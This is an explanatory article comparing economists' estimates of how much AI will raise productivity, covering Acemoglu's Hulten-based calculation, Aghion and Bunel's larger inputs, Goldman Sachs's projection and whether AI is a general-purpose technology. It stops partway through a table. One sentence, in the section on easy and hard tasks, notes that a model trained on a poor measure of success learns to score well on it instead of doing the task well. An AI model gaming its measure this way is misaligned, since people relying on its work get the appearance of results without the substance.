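# How much will AI raise productivity? The economic estimates and the assumptions behind them

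## What the estimates measure, and what a general-purpose technology is

Productivity is how much an economy produces relative to the labour and capital it uses, and its growth is the main source of rising incomes over the long run. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have tried to estimate how much AI will add to that growth over a decade. Their estimates differ more than tenfold. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) puts the addition at about 0.07 percentage points a year. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) use the same formula with different inputs and get 0.68 points. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at Goldman Sachs project just under 1.5 points a year for the United States.

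Goldman Sachs estimates how much AI will add to the growth of labour productivity, while Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, estimates how much it will add to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). The same technology can raise labour productivity by nearly twice as much as TFP, so part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Much of the rest is about whether AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

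### Labour productivity, TFP and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is that output divided by hours worked, or by the number of workers. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined, where capital includes machines, buildings and software.

Suppose an accounting firm's staff complete more tax returns per hour than before. If the owner has bought them faster computers, some of the improvement comes from extra capital, and labour productivity rises by more than TFP. If the same staff with the same computers have found a better way to check a return, labour productivity and TFP rise together. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of additional labour and capital.

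The usual equation for this makes the conversion between the measures simple. Write α for the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Then:

growth of GDP = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Now hold labour fixed and let TFP rise. Output goes up at once. Higher output makes new investment worthwhile, and the new capital raises output again. If capital ends up growing in step with output, the capital term equals α × growth of GDP, and moving it to the left-hand side gives:

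growth of GDP = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − α)

With a capital share of 0.43, the divisor is 0.57, so a 1% gain in TFP raises GDP by about 1.75%. Hours worked do not change, so labour productivity rises by the same percentage.

Multiplying by 1.75 turns Acemoglu's 0.07 points of TFP into about 0.12 points of labour productivity, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 into about 1.2. The gap between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Goldman Sachs's shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.3. Acemoglu's figure is still only about a twelfth of Goldman Sachs's, so the difference in units explains little of that gap. The factor of 1.75 assumes that investment has fully caught up, but capital takes years to build, so the right factor within a single decade may be lower.

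Lists of forecasts often mix different measures. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) puts fourteen forecasts in one column headed "Annual Excess Growth". They include a 2024 estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points for the United States, by economists at the OECD, the research organisation of mostly rich countries. They also include a 2025 estimate by largely the same team, of 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI. The 2025 range is about twice as high partly because it is for labour productivity, while the 2024 range is for TFP. The OECD team's own conversion of the 2024 range to labour productivity is 0.4 to 0.9 points.

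### Ten-year totals, annual rates and what happens afterwards

Acemoglu's formula produces a total for the decade, roughly 0.7%, and dividing by ten gives the annual 0.07 points. Division works well for small totals but overstates the annual rate for larger ones, because growth compounds. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that compares several estimates, uses the formula ln(1 + g) ÷ years, where g is the total gain written as a decimal. The tool includes a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors. In that paper's most extreme scenario, TFP rises 13.4% in six years, which is 2.23 points a year by plain division and 2.10 by the tool's formula.

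The estimates do not all cover the same decade. Aghion and Bunel's covers the ten years from 2024. Hatzius and colleagues start their ten years when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and computer code. They did not try to predict when that would be.

An annual rate for a ten-year period also doesn't show what happens afterward. Suppose productivity would grow by 1.5% a year without AI, and AI adds 0.68 points a year for ten years and then stops adding to growth. Productivity would be about 7% higher after ten years than without AI, and still about 7% higher after thirty. If AI kept adding 0.68 points a year, the difference after thirty years would be about 22% and still growing. Economists call the first case a gain in the level of productivity and the second a rise in its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and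 colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of the first. Productivity growth rose while people were installing light bulbs and fell back once the market was saturated, but output per hour stayed permanently higher.

The three headline numbers all describe gains in level. Aghion and Bunel say this extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. They also expect AI to raise growth permanently by helping people produce new ideas, but they leave that effect out of the 0.68. The effect could be large. Cunningham summarises a 2023 essay in which Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek supposed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a gain in level of 18% over ten years. They then added one percentage point a year for faster innovation. In this projection, output nearly doubled in twenty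 years, compared with a rise of 33% in their baseline without AI.

### Tasks and jobs

All three headline estimates start from tasks. A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as checking an invoice or drafting a letter to a client. Economists who use this approach treat a job as a bundle of tasks because AI seldom takes over a whole job. If AI halves the time needed for a task that fills a fifth of the working day, it saves a tenth of the day.

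The lists of tasks come mostly from O*NET, a database of what people do in more than 900 American occupations. Hatzius and colleagues went through its categories of work activity and judged which ones generative AI could perform. In their main case, they assumed AI could handle work up to level 4 on O*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. Calculating the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6. They then weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity to estimate the share of its workload that AI could replace. About two-thirds of occupations contained some work that AI could replace, but it made up only a quarter of all work, so counting jobs instead of tasks would have produced a number more than twice as large.

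The main limitation of the method is that a list of tasks describes the economy as it is today. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by David Autor and co-authors, who found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The Hatzius estimate partly allows for new occupations by assuming that most displaced workers find jobs in them. Other forecasters make no such allowance. Cunningham quotes a warning from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, that its 2025 projection does not account for new products or changes in the quality of existing ones.

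### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition

New products and new kinds of work are central to the idea of a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"*, gave the idea its standard form in a working paper of 1992, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They had in mind the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Technologies of this sort, in their definition, have three properties:

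- **Wide use.** Many industries use the technology as an input.
- **Continuing improvement.** The core technology has room to get better for a long time after its introduction.
- **Complementary innovation.** Improvements in the core make research and development in the user industries more productive, and firms there respond with new products, processes and ways of organising work.

The third property is central to their model. The makers of the core technology choose its quality, z, and firms in each user industry choose how much to invest in their own inventions, T. The key assumption is that one more unit of T earns a higher return when z is higher (mathematically, the cross-derivative of the user industry's payoff with respect to z and T is positive). So when chips become faster and cheaper, it becomes worthwhile for a camera maker to design a digital camera. Sales of digital cameras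 enlarge the market for chips, which raises the return on designing a better chip. Better chips then make further inventions worthwhile for camera makers and for firms in other industries.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also drew a less optimistic conclusion from the same model. The chip maker cannot charge for all the value its chips create in cameras, and the camera maker receives nothing for the benefit that other chip users get from the larger chip market. Each therefore invests less than would be best for everyone, and innovation comes "too little, too late". An economy can have a general-purpose technology and still gain less from it, and later, than it could.

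The gains from a general-purpose technology can come from uses very different from its first one, as electricity shows. According to Aghion and Bunel, early electrified factories kept the layout of the water mill, with every machine lined up along one central rotating shaft. Output per worker rose substantially only after engineers built motors small enough to give each machine its own. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, which led to the assembly line. An estimate based on what electricity saved in turning the shaft would have left out the gains from the assembly line.

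### Does generative AI meet the definition?

Several groups of economists considered this question in 2025 and 2026, and all leaned towards yes. The fullest review of the evidence is *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026).

Surveys of how widely AI is used give very different figures because they sample different kinds of firms. The US Census Bureau found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, few of which are large. McKinsey's sample is not representative and leans heavily towards big corporations, and Baily and colleagues conclude that large firms use AI far more than small ones. Among American workers, the polling company Gallup found in late 2025 that half had used AI at work and 13% used it every day.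 Use is therefore widespread, but for most people it is still occasional. It also varies by sector. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, against an average of 7% across all sectors.

The case for continuing improvement is stronger. Baily and colleagues look at costs because productivity rises only when people can do more at the same cost, which better benchmark scores alone do not show. A $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations a second) in 2007, and a $299 chip delivered 15.1 in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell nearly sixtyfold. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. They identify data as one constraint, because developers have already used the text richest in information, such as encyclopedias and scientific articles, and gain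 less from the noisier text that remains.

Complementary innovation is harder to establish. Baily and colleagues list ChatGPT itself (a conversational interface to models that previously required some programming), coding assistants, software kits that connect AI models to robots, and agents that handle medical appointments and insurance claims. Most of these come from AI and software companies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's mechanism depends on inventions by users, such as hospitals, banks and factories, and the review has less evidence of these. Baily and colleagues' case studies of healthcare, finance and electricity supply found companies experimenting with ways to cut costs. These companies were often held back by regulation, skill shortages or expense, and some were disappointed with the results so far.

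Better evidence on users comes from software development. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who use generative AI experiment more with code libraries that are new to them and produce combinations of libraries that nobody had used before. This is measurable complementary innovation, though in the industry closest to AI.

Baily and colleagues call all this "suggestive evidence". Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) are firmer in a shorter paper from the same year, *Generative AI: What Type of Technology?*, writing that the emerging evidence "indicates" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) judge in an OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, that it "appears to exhibit the defining characteristics". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff at the US Federal Reserve, also find in *Artificial Intelligence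 and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to have all three properties, but they rely on the 2025 paper by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, so their judgement is hardly independent. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far.

*Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), an earlier paper by AI researchers, argued that large language models are too varied a group to count as a general-purpose technology. It used a stricter definition, by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, under which a general-purpose technology must also be a single, recognisable technology. The researchers also doubted that models would work reliably on material unlike their training data, which would limit their use in smaller communities and languages. The first objection depends on the choice of definition,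 since Bresnahan and Trajtenberg have no such requirement. The second was a prediction about usefulness, and the spread of AI since 2023 is evidence against it, at least in the United States, where most of the surveys come from.

Even firmly establishing that AI is a general-purpose technology would not show how much it will raise productivity. None of the three properties has a threshold, and a technology could have all of them and still add little within ten years. But the definition separates three sources of gain, and a forecaster can count one of them and leave out the others. For example, a calculation that multiplies today's tasks by today's cost savings counts the gains from wide use but may miss the other two. Interpreting an estimate therefore requires knowing which of the three properties it counts.

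## Acemoglu's estimate and Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's calculation rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving in one activity of an efficient economy raises aggregate TFP by the percentage saved times the activity's share of GDP. If handling invoices accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

The formula is surprisingly simple, given that cheaper invoice handling would have further effects. Firms might move clerks into sales, for example, or send more invoices. The theorem holds because these effects add almost nothing to GDP when the improvement is small.

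### Deriving the theorem

Suppose the economy is a list of tasks. Task i uses an amount xᵢ of labour and capital (a single input, for simplicity) and turns each unit of it into Aᵢ units of output, so its output is yᵢ = Aᵢxᵢ. If that output sells at price pᵢ, GDP is the sum over all tasks:

Y = Σ pᵢyᵢ

Now AI raises productivity slightly in some tasks, so Aᵢ changes by a small amount dAᵢ. Firms may respond by moving labour and capital between tasks, so xᵢ changes by dxᵢ. To find the change in real GDP, hold prices at their old level and add up the changes in output:

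dY = Σ pᵢxᵢdAᵢ + Σ pᵢAᵢdxᵢ

The term with dAᵢ is the direct gain from each task yielding more with the inputs it already has. The term with dxᵢ is the effect of reallocation, where pᵢAᵢ is the value of what one more unit of input produces in task i. Competition makes this value the same in every task, because firms bid inputs away from tasks where they produce less value. The total amount of input is fixed, so any input added to one task must come from others. Since the values are equal, the gains and losses cancel and the reallocation term is zero.

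Dividing what remains by Y gives:

dY ÷ Y = Σ (pᵢyᵢ ÷ Y) × (dAᵢ ÷ Aᵢ)

Total inputs have not changed, so the left-hand side is the growth of TFP. On the right, pᵢyᵢ ÷ Y is the task's share of GDP, and dAᵢ ÷ Aᵢ is, for a small change, the proportional fall in its cost. In words:

TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average cost saving

Real improvements are not infinitely small, so reallocation matters a little. Suppose AI makes a task 1% more productive and 1% of the economy's inputs move into it. Those inputs now produce at most 1% more value, so the move adds at most 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of GDP. Economists call this a second-order effect. If both figures were 10%, the move could add as much as 1% of GDP, which would no longer be negligible.

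### The four inputs

Acemoglu splits the share of affected tasks into an exposed share and a profitable share. He also splits the cost saving into a saving on labour and labour's share of the cost.

Acemoglu puts the exposed share at 20%, based on work by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. They had both people and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, rate the tasks in O*NET. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Acemoglu used GPT-4's ratings and weighted the tasks by value. The raters judged tasks from written descriptions, and nobody timed workers doing them.

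Many exposed tasks would cost more to automate than the automation would save. The profitable share, 23%, comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. The researchers estimated the cost of building a sufficiently accurate system for each task and compared it with the wages the system would save. In one example, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking the quality of food. A system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across the economy, the tasks that would be profitable to automate account for 23% of the wages paid for vision work.

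The researchers explain in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* that they chose computer vision because it has better cost estimates than language models and is similar enough to have similar economic effects. Acemoglu also applies the 23% to the next ten years, although MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, an announcement from the laboratory where some of the team work, presents it as the share that is "currently" viable.

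The 27% labour cost saving is the average of results from two studies of workers. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time, and graders rated its work more highly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-service agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. The gain ranged from about a third for the least skilled agents to almost nothing for the most experienced.

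The two percentages measure slightly different things, since a 14% increase in output per hour is only a 12% saving in time. Correcting for this would lower the average to 26% and hardly change the result.

Acemoglu left a third experiment out of the average. Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Including it would raise the average saving to about 37%.

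The last input is the labour share, 53.5%. AI in these studies saves labour, but a task also uses computers and office space, so a 27% saving on labour is a smaller saving on total cost. The full calculation is:

- Affected share of GDP: 20% × 23% = 4.6%
- Saving on total cost: 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%
- TFP gain over ten years: 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu estimated 0.71% in his first draft, from April 2024, and lowered the figure the following month. His robustness checks with other inputs give results near 0.9%, as does including the programming experiment in the average.

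### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments studied tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He defines an easy task as one with a reliable measure of success and a simple relation between the action taken and whether it succeeds. Checking someone's identity before unlocking a door is easy in this sense. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the right answer depends on many details of the patient's history, and no large body of data records which diagnoses were correct.

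He classes about 73% of exposed tasks as easy and keeps the 27% saving for them. For hard tasks he assumes a saving of 7%, about a quarter as much. No experiment measured that 7%. The average labour saving then falls:

(73% × 27%) + (27% × 7%) = 21.6%

With the other inputs unchanged, the TFP gain is 0.53%. Higher TFP also makes more investment worthwhile. When that investment is included, using the conversion in the previous section, TFP gains of 0.53% and 0.66% become GDP gains of 0.93% and 1.16%. A larger investment response would raise the GDP gain to about 1.56%.

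### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu calls his inputs speculative but regards his result of 0.66% as an upper bound. His savings estimates come from tasks that suit AI, so applying them to all profitable tasks should overstate the gain. The bound covers only gains from automating existing tasks and helping workers do them. He leaves out three other sources of gain.

Acemoglu expects little productivity gain from AI improving tasks that machines already perform, because generative AI affects work such as writing and analysis, not the work that robots and earlier software took over. He also thinks AI's effect on science is unlikely to change the economy much within ten years.

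The third omission, new tasks, is harder to justify if the estimate is meant as an upper bound, because Acemoglu himself thinks new tasks could bring large gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports him saying that AI would make a real difference if it let workers do things they could not do before. But he doubts that companies are building such AI. In MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he called the marketing of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". He also warns that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, would raise GDP while making people worse off.

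Acemoglu's estimate excludes new tasks, so if AI is a general-purpose technology, the estimate omits most complementary innovation. It also barely accounts for continuing improvement in AI, since Acemoglu applies savings from systems of 2023 and earlier to the whole decade.

### Do the theorem's conditions hold?

Hulten's theorem assumes small changes, competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). If these assumptions fail badly, the theorem would give the wrong answer even with accurate data.

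David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the effects of large improvements in 2019. Hulten's theorem weights an improvement by the task's share of GDP before the change, but a large improvement alters that share. If tasks are complements, meaning that producing more requires more of all of them, a task that becomes much cheaper takes up a shrinking share of spending, so further improvements in it add less to GDP.

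For example, suppose a task that makes up 20% of GDP becomes ten times as productive. If its share stayed at 20%, GDP would rise by 58%. If tasks were perfect complements, output that used to take 100 units of input would take 82, because the improved task would need 2 units instead of 20 and everything else would still need 80. GDP would rise by only 22%. Even if the task needed no input, the gain would be 25%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call the tasks that hold back output in this way "weak links".

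The scenarios in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, fit this pattern. The MIT Stone Center compared the simple product of their inputs with the results of the full model. Both are about 0.7% in the modest scenario, but the product overstates the gain by more as the changes get larger. It gives 3.24% against the model's 3.1% in the substantial scenario, and 14.4% against 13.4% in the extreme scenario.

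The approximation in Hulten's theorem does not explain Acemoglu's low estimate, because the changes he considers are too small for the error to matter much. With his inputs, the exact gain is 0.67% if tasks are perfect complements and 0.72% if each task keeps a constant share of spending.

The condition of competitive markets is more doubtful. If a monopolist restricts output to keep prices high, extra inputs would produce more value there than elsewhere, so the reallocation term is no longer zero. The formula then misses the gain when AI draws inputs into such a firm, or the loss when AI pushes them out. Wages can also overstate the gain from AI. Suppose AI replaces an hour's work by someone who earns $30 but would earn $25 in any other job. The firm saves $30, but the economy gains only the $25 of work that person can now do elsewhere.

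The condition also fails in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, where inventions benefit firms that do not pay for them. Such an invention adds more to GDP than its price reflects, so the formula gives too low a figure.

Constant returns are doubtful for a similar reason. An AI system costs a lot to build but little to copy. The bakery in Svanberg and colleagues' example cannot justify the cost of its own vision system, but a supplier that sold one system to thousands of bakeries might charge each less than $14,000 a year. The cost per user would then fall as use spread, and more tasks could become profitable to automate. A calculation that holds the share of profitable tasks fixed leaves this out.

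### Has the line between easy and hard tasks held up?

Some of AI's most striking results by late 2026 were in mathematics and software. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, write that an explosion of capabilities is already happening, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They still think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% more reasonable. People can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so the results in both fields fit one of Acemoglu's marks of an easy task, a reliable measure of success.

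Mathematical proofs do not meet the other criterion, because no simple relation connects their steps with success. If one did, mathematicians would have settled the great open problems long ago. Developers can get around this by trial and error. A model makes many attempts, a checker picks out those that work, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The model can then go beyond the human examples it started from. In mathematics, models have already passed a limit that Acemoglu described in July 2025. He said that models which mimic people are "not gonna get much better than the human decision makers", according to Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025).

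His argument is stronger for work that nobody can easily check. A manager who hires someone may never find out whether another candidate would have done the job better, so a model has little to learn from. Training on a poor measure of success can also do harm, because the model learns to score well on the measure instead of doing the task well. Acemoglu raised a related worry in October 2026, in an online debate that Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence".

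The distinction between easy and hard tasks affects the estimate less than one might expect. If AI saved as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, the gain would only rise from 0.53% back to 0.66%. If it saved 80% of labour cost on easy tasks and still 7% on hard ones, the gain would be about 1.5%. The gain stays small in both cases because AI affects only 4.6% of GDP in the calculation.

### Has Acemoglu changed his mind?

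Acemoglu has defended the estimate since he published it. In 2025, HCAMag's *Nobel laureate says AI will take over only 5% of jobs* quoted him saying "the basis of my prediction, uncertain though it may be, still remains". The headline is misleading because the 5% is his 4.6% rounded up and refers to tasks, weighted by value, not to jobs. In May 2026, DigitalToday reported that he had told *MIT Technology Review* his view had not changed much in two years. He pointed out that AI had not clearly affected employment or layoffs. That is weak evidence about productivity, because a firm can use AI to produce more with the same staff.

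A month later, Lichtenberg reported roughly 0.55% for TFP over the next decade, about 5% of tasks, and 1% or 1.5% for GDP, all close to the published figures. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Acemoglu again expected AI to replace less than 5% of work within ten years. He called AI's achievements in coding and radiology remarkable but said they were limited to laboratory settings where the context is clear. His claim about coding is out of date, since programmers now use AI in their everyday work. In November 2026, the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, still listed his original four inputs and the result of 0.66% in its online tool.

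## Why other task-based estimates are larger

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but put a larger number in each of its four places.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
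| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The four differences multiply to a factor of about ten, although none is enormous on its own. The last column uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so its percentages don't depend on the order in which one changes the inputs. For the exposed share, ln 3 ÷ ln 10.3 gives 47%.

With their lowest values (18.5% exposed, 23% profitable and a 27% saving), Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu. With their highest (68%, 80% and 40%), they get 1.24 points.

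Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's value for the labour share. They probably used a figure he later revised, since a share of 57% reproduces the 0.71% in his first draft. Only the other three inputs are in real dispute.

### How much work can AI affect?

The 60% comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund. They scored whole occupations for exposure to AI, based on the abilities each requires, and found that about 60% of American workers are in highly exposed occupations. Aghion and Bunel note that the study looks at abilities instead of tasks, but they still use its result as a share of tasks. People in a highly exposed occupation can spend much of the week on work that AI cannot do.

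Aghion and Bunel's assumption that 60% of tasks are exposed to AI is high. Korinek and colleagues count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work, and 62.4% of American workers hold these jobs. For 60% of all tasks to be exposed, AI would have to help with nearly everything these people do. Korinek and colleagues treat that as a long-run ceiling. The number of workers in exposed occupations isn't evidence that AI will reach that ceiling by 2034, although AI has improved so fast that it might. If Aghion and Bunel had used an exposed share of 20% and kept their other inputs, their estimate would have been 0.23 points a year instead of 0.68.

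Acemoglu's 20% may be too low. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon gets 40% from the same study by Eloundou and co-authors. Eloundou's team sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could complete, and gave each band a score: none (0), up to 50% (0.25), 50–90% (0.5), 90–99% (0.75), or all of it (1). According to Arnon, Acemoglu read each score as the share of a task that AI could complete. He counted only tasks with a share above half, so he left out the 50–90% band, which scored 0.5.

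Arnon includes the middle band and counts 70% of each task in it, the midpoint of the range. Using the original scores as weights gives an exposed share of 38%, so his result depends mainly on including the middle band and hardly at all on the exact weights. His reading fits the definitions of the bands better than Acemoglu's. Doubling the exposed share would double Acemoglu's result to about 0.13 percentage points a year.

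### Is the 23% for today or for ten years from now?

Svanberg and colleagues' 23% is the share that is profitable to automate at current costs. Aghion and Bunel object that applying this figure to the whole decade, as Acemoglu does, assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Arnon assumes that firms will "eventually" automate this share, though he lets the share grow later.

Svanberg and colleagues also estimated how the profitable share would grow if costs fell by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. Aghion and Bunel used those projections to put the share at about 80% after ten years in the fastest case. They chose a share of 50% as their baseline, which corresponds to costs falling by 22% a year, the recent rate for computing. At that rate, computing would cost a twelfth as much after ten years.

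This step is weak because computing is only one of the costs. A firm must also prepare its data, connect the AI to its other software, check the output and train its staff. Suppose a system costs $100,000 a year, of which $40,000 is for computing. Even if computing became free, the system would still cost $60,000. In an interview for Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), Acemoglu agreed that AI would become better and cheaper but doubted that more data and more chips would speed this up. He also expected small organisations to adopt AI slowly.

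The price of AI itself has fallen far faster than 22% a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, while a fall of 22% is only 1.3-fold. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that this fall is six times faster than the fall in the cost of computing. Most of it must therefore come from better models rather than cheaper chips.

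Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one with annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Even the 3.2-fold fall is much faster than Aghion and Bunel assume.

These figures are for running a model on test questions, so they cover the $40,000 in the example but not the $60,000. Some of the other costs are falling too, because programmers now use AI to write the software that connects a model to a firm's systems. A profitable share near 50% by 2034 is therefore more plausible than 23%, although computing prices alone do not establish it. Changing only that share from 23% to 50% would raise Acemoglu's estimate of the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 1.4%.

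### Time saved and output gained

Aghion and Bunel's labour cost saving of 40% is the average result of three experiments, including a programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that he excluded it because the task was unusually simple and the coding assistant had been trained extensively on it. For customer-service agents, Aghion and Bunel use a gain of 25% instead of 14%, because the gain grew during the first months and then settled at around 25%.

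Both averages combine percentages for time saved with percentages for extra output, which differ greatly when effects are large. A worker who needs 40% less time for a one-hour task finishes it in 36 minutes, and so completes 60 ÷ 36 = 1.67 tasks per hour, or 67% more output. Similarly, the 56% time saving in the programming experiment means 126% more output per hour.

In the supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief converted the results of seven experiments into output per hour. This raised the average gain from 37% to 57% by their count, though the converted figures they list average 55%. Without the three coding experiments, the average rose from 31% to 41%. In their own projection, they assume a gain of 30%, which they regard as conservative.

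Acemoglu's formula needs a saving in labour cost, so 57% would be the wrong figure to use in it. A worker who takes 40% less time saves 40% of the labour cost, even though output per hour rises by 67%. Converting the seven results into time saved gives an average of 33%, or 28% without coding. The 28% is close to Acemoglu's 27%, so his figure is reasonable if the coding experiments are unrepresentative. Excluding them is harder to defend now that programmers use AI every day, but including them would add only a few points to the average saving.

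Combining the better-supported inputs (40% exposed, 50% profitable, a 28% saving and Acemoglu's labour share) gives a TFP gain of 3.0% over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year. That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate and less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. The 3.0% estimate could still be too high, because AI may save less on the tasks that only Arnon counts as exposed.

### Goldman Sachs's estimate and its reply to Acemoglu

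Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that 25% of work is exposed to AI, close to Acemoglu's 20%. But they assumed firms would eventually automate all of that work, whereas in Acemoglu's estimate firms automate 4.6% of tasks. The Goldman Sachs estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year combines the higher output of workers who keep their jobs with the effects of displacing other workers and re-employing most of them.

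The result is sensitive to these assumptions. In the bank's alternative scenarios, it ranges from 0.3 points a year if AI turns out much less powerful to 2.9 if much more powerful. If adoption takes thirty years instead of ten, the estimate falls from 1.5 points a year to 0.5.

Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the estimate, replied to Acemoglu in the 2024 Goldman Sachs report. He first converted the bank's 15% gain in labour productivity into a TFP gain of 9.2%, to compare it with Acemoglu's lower figure of 0.53%. He then divided the gap of 8.7 percentage points among their assumptions:

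- **Profitability:** 4.3 points, because Goldman Sachs counts all exposed tasks and not only those that are cost-effective today.
- **Re-employment and new tasks:** 2.4 points.
- **Savings and output:** 1.7 points, from larger cost savings and more production by workers who keep their jobs.
- **Exposure:** 0.3 points.

Briggs objects that Acemoglu ignores the gains from moving displaced workers into new jobs, but this is only partly right. Hulten's theorem already assumes that workers will use the time AI saves them to produce something else of equal value, since otherwise that time would be worth nothing to the economy. Re-employment adds more only if the new work is worth more than the old, for example because AI has made new products possible.

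Briggs cites research by Autor and co-authors, which implies that new occupations account for more than 85% of employment growth over the past 80 years. This supports the idea that displaced workers will find new jobs, but it does not show how much more productive they will be in them.

Briggs largely agreed with Acemoglu about profitability, the largest item, over the next decade. He wrote that many exposed tasks are not worth automating today and may still not be in ten years. He disagreed about the longer run, when he expected costs to fall as they had for earlier technologies. That view is consistent with the 1.5 points a year, which apply only once adoption is widespread.

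Goldman Sachs's actual forecast is much lower, with AI adding 0.4 percentage points to annual US GDP growth by 2034 and having a measurable effect from 2027. This is partly because the bank's forecasts already included ordinary technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect would count some of it twice. Underlying productivity growth had also been slowing.

Briggs calculates that, without these offsets, the forecast means AI raises GDP by 6.1% by 2034. Even for the same decade and measure, this is almost seven times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that a Goldman Sachs economist was still urging patience in July 2026.

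### Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. The scenarios are meant to show what a given set of beliefs about AI implies for the economy by the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues do not say which scenario is most likely.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
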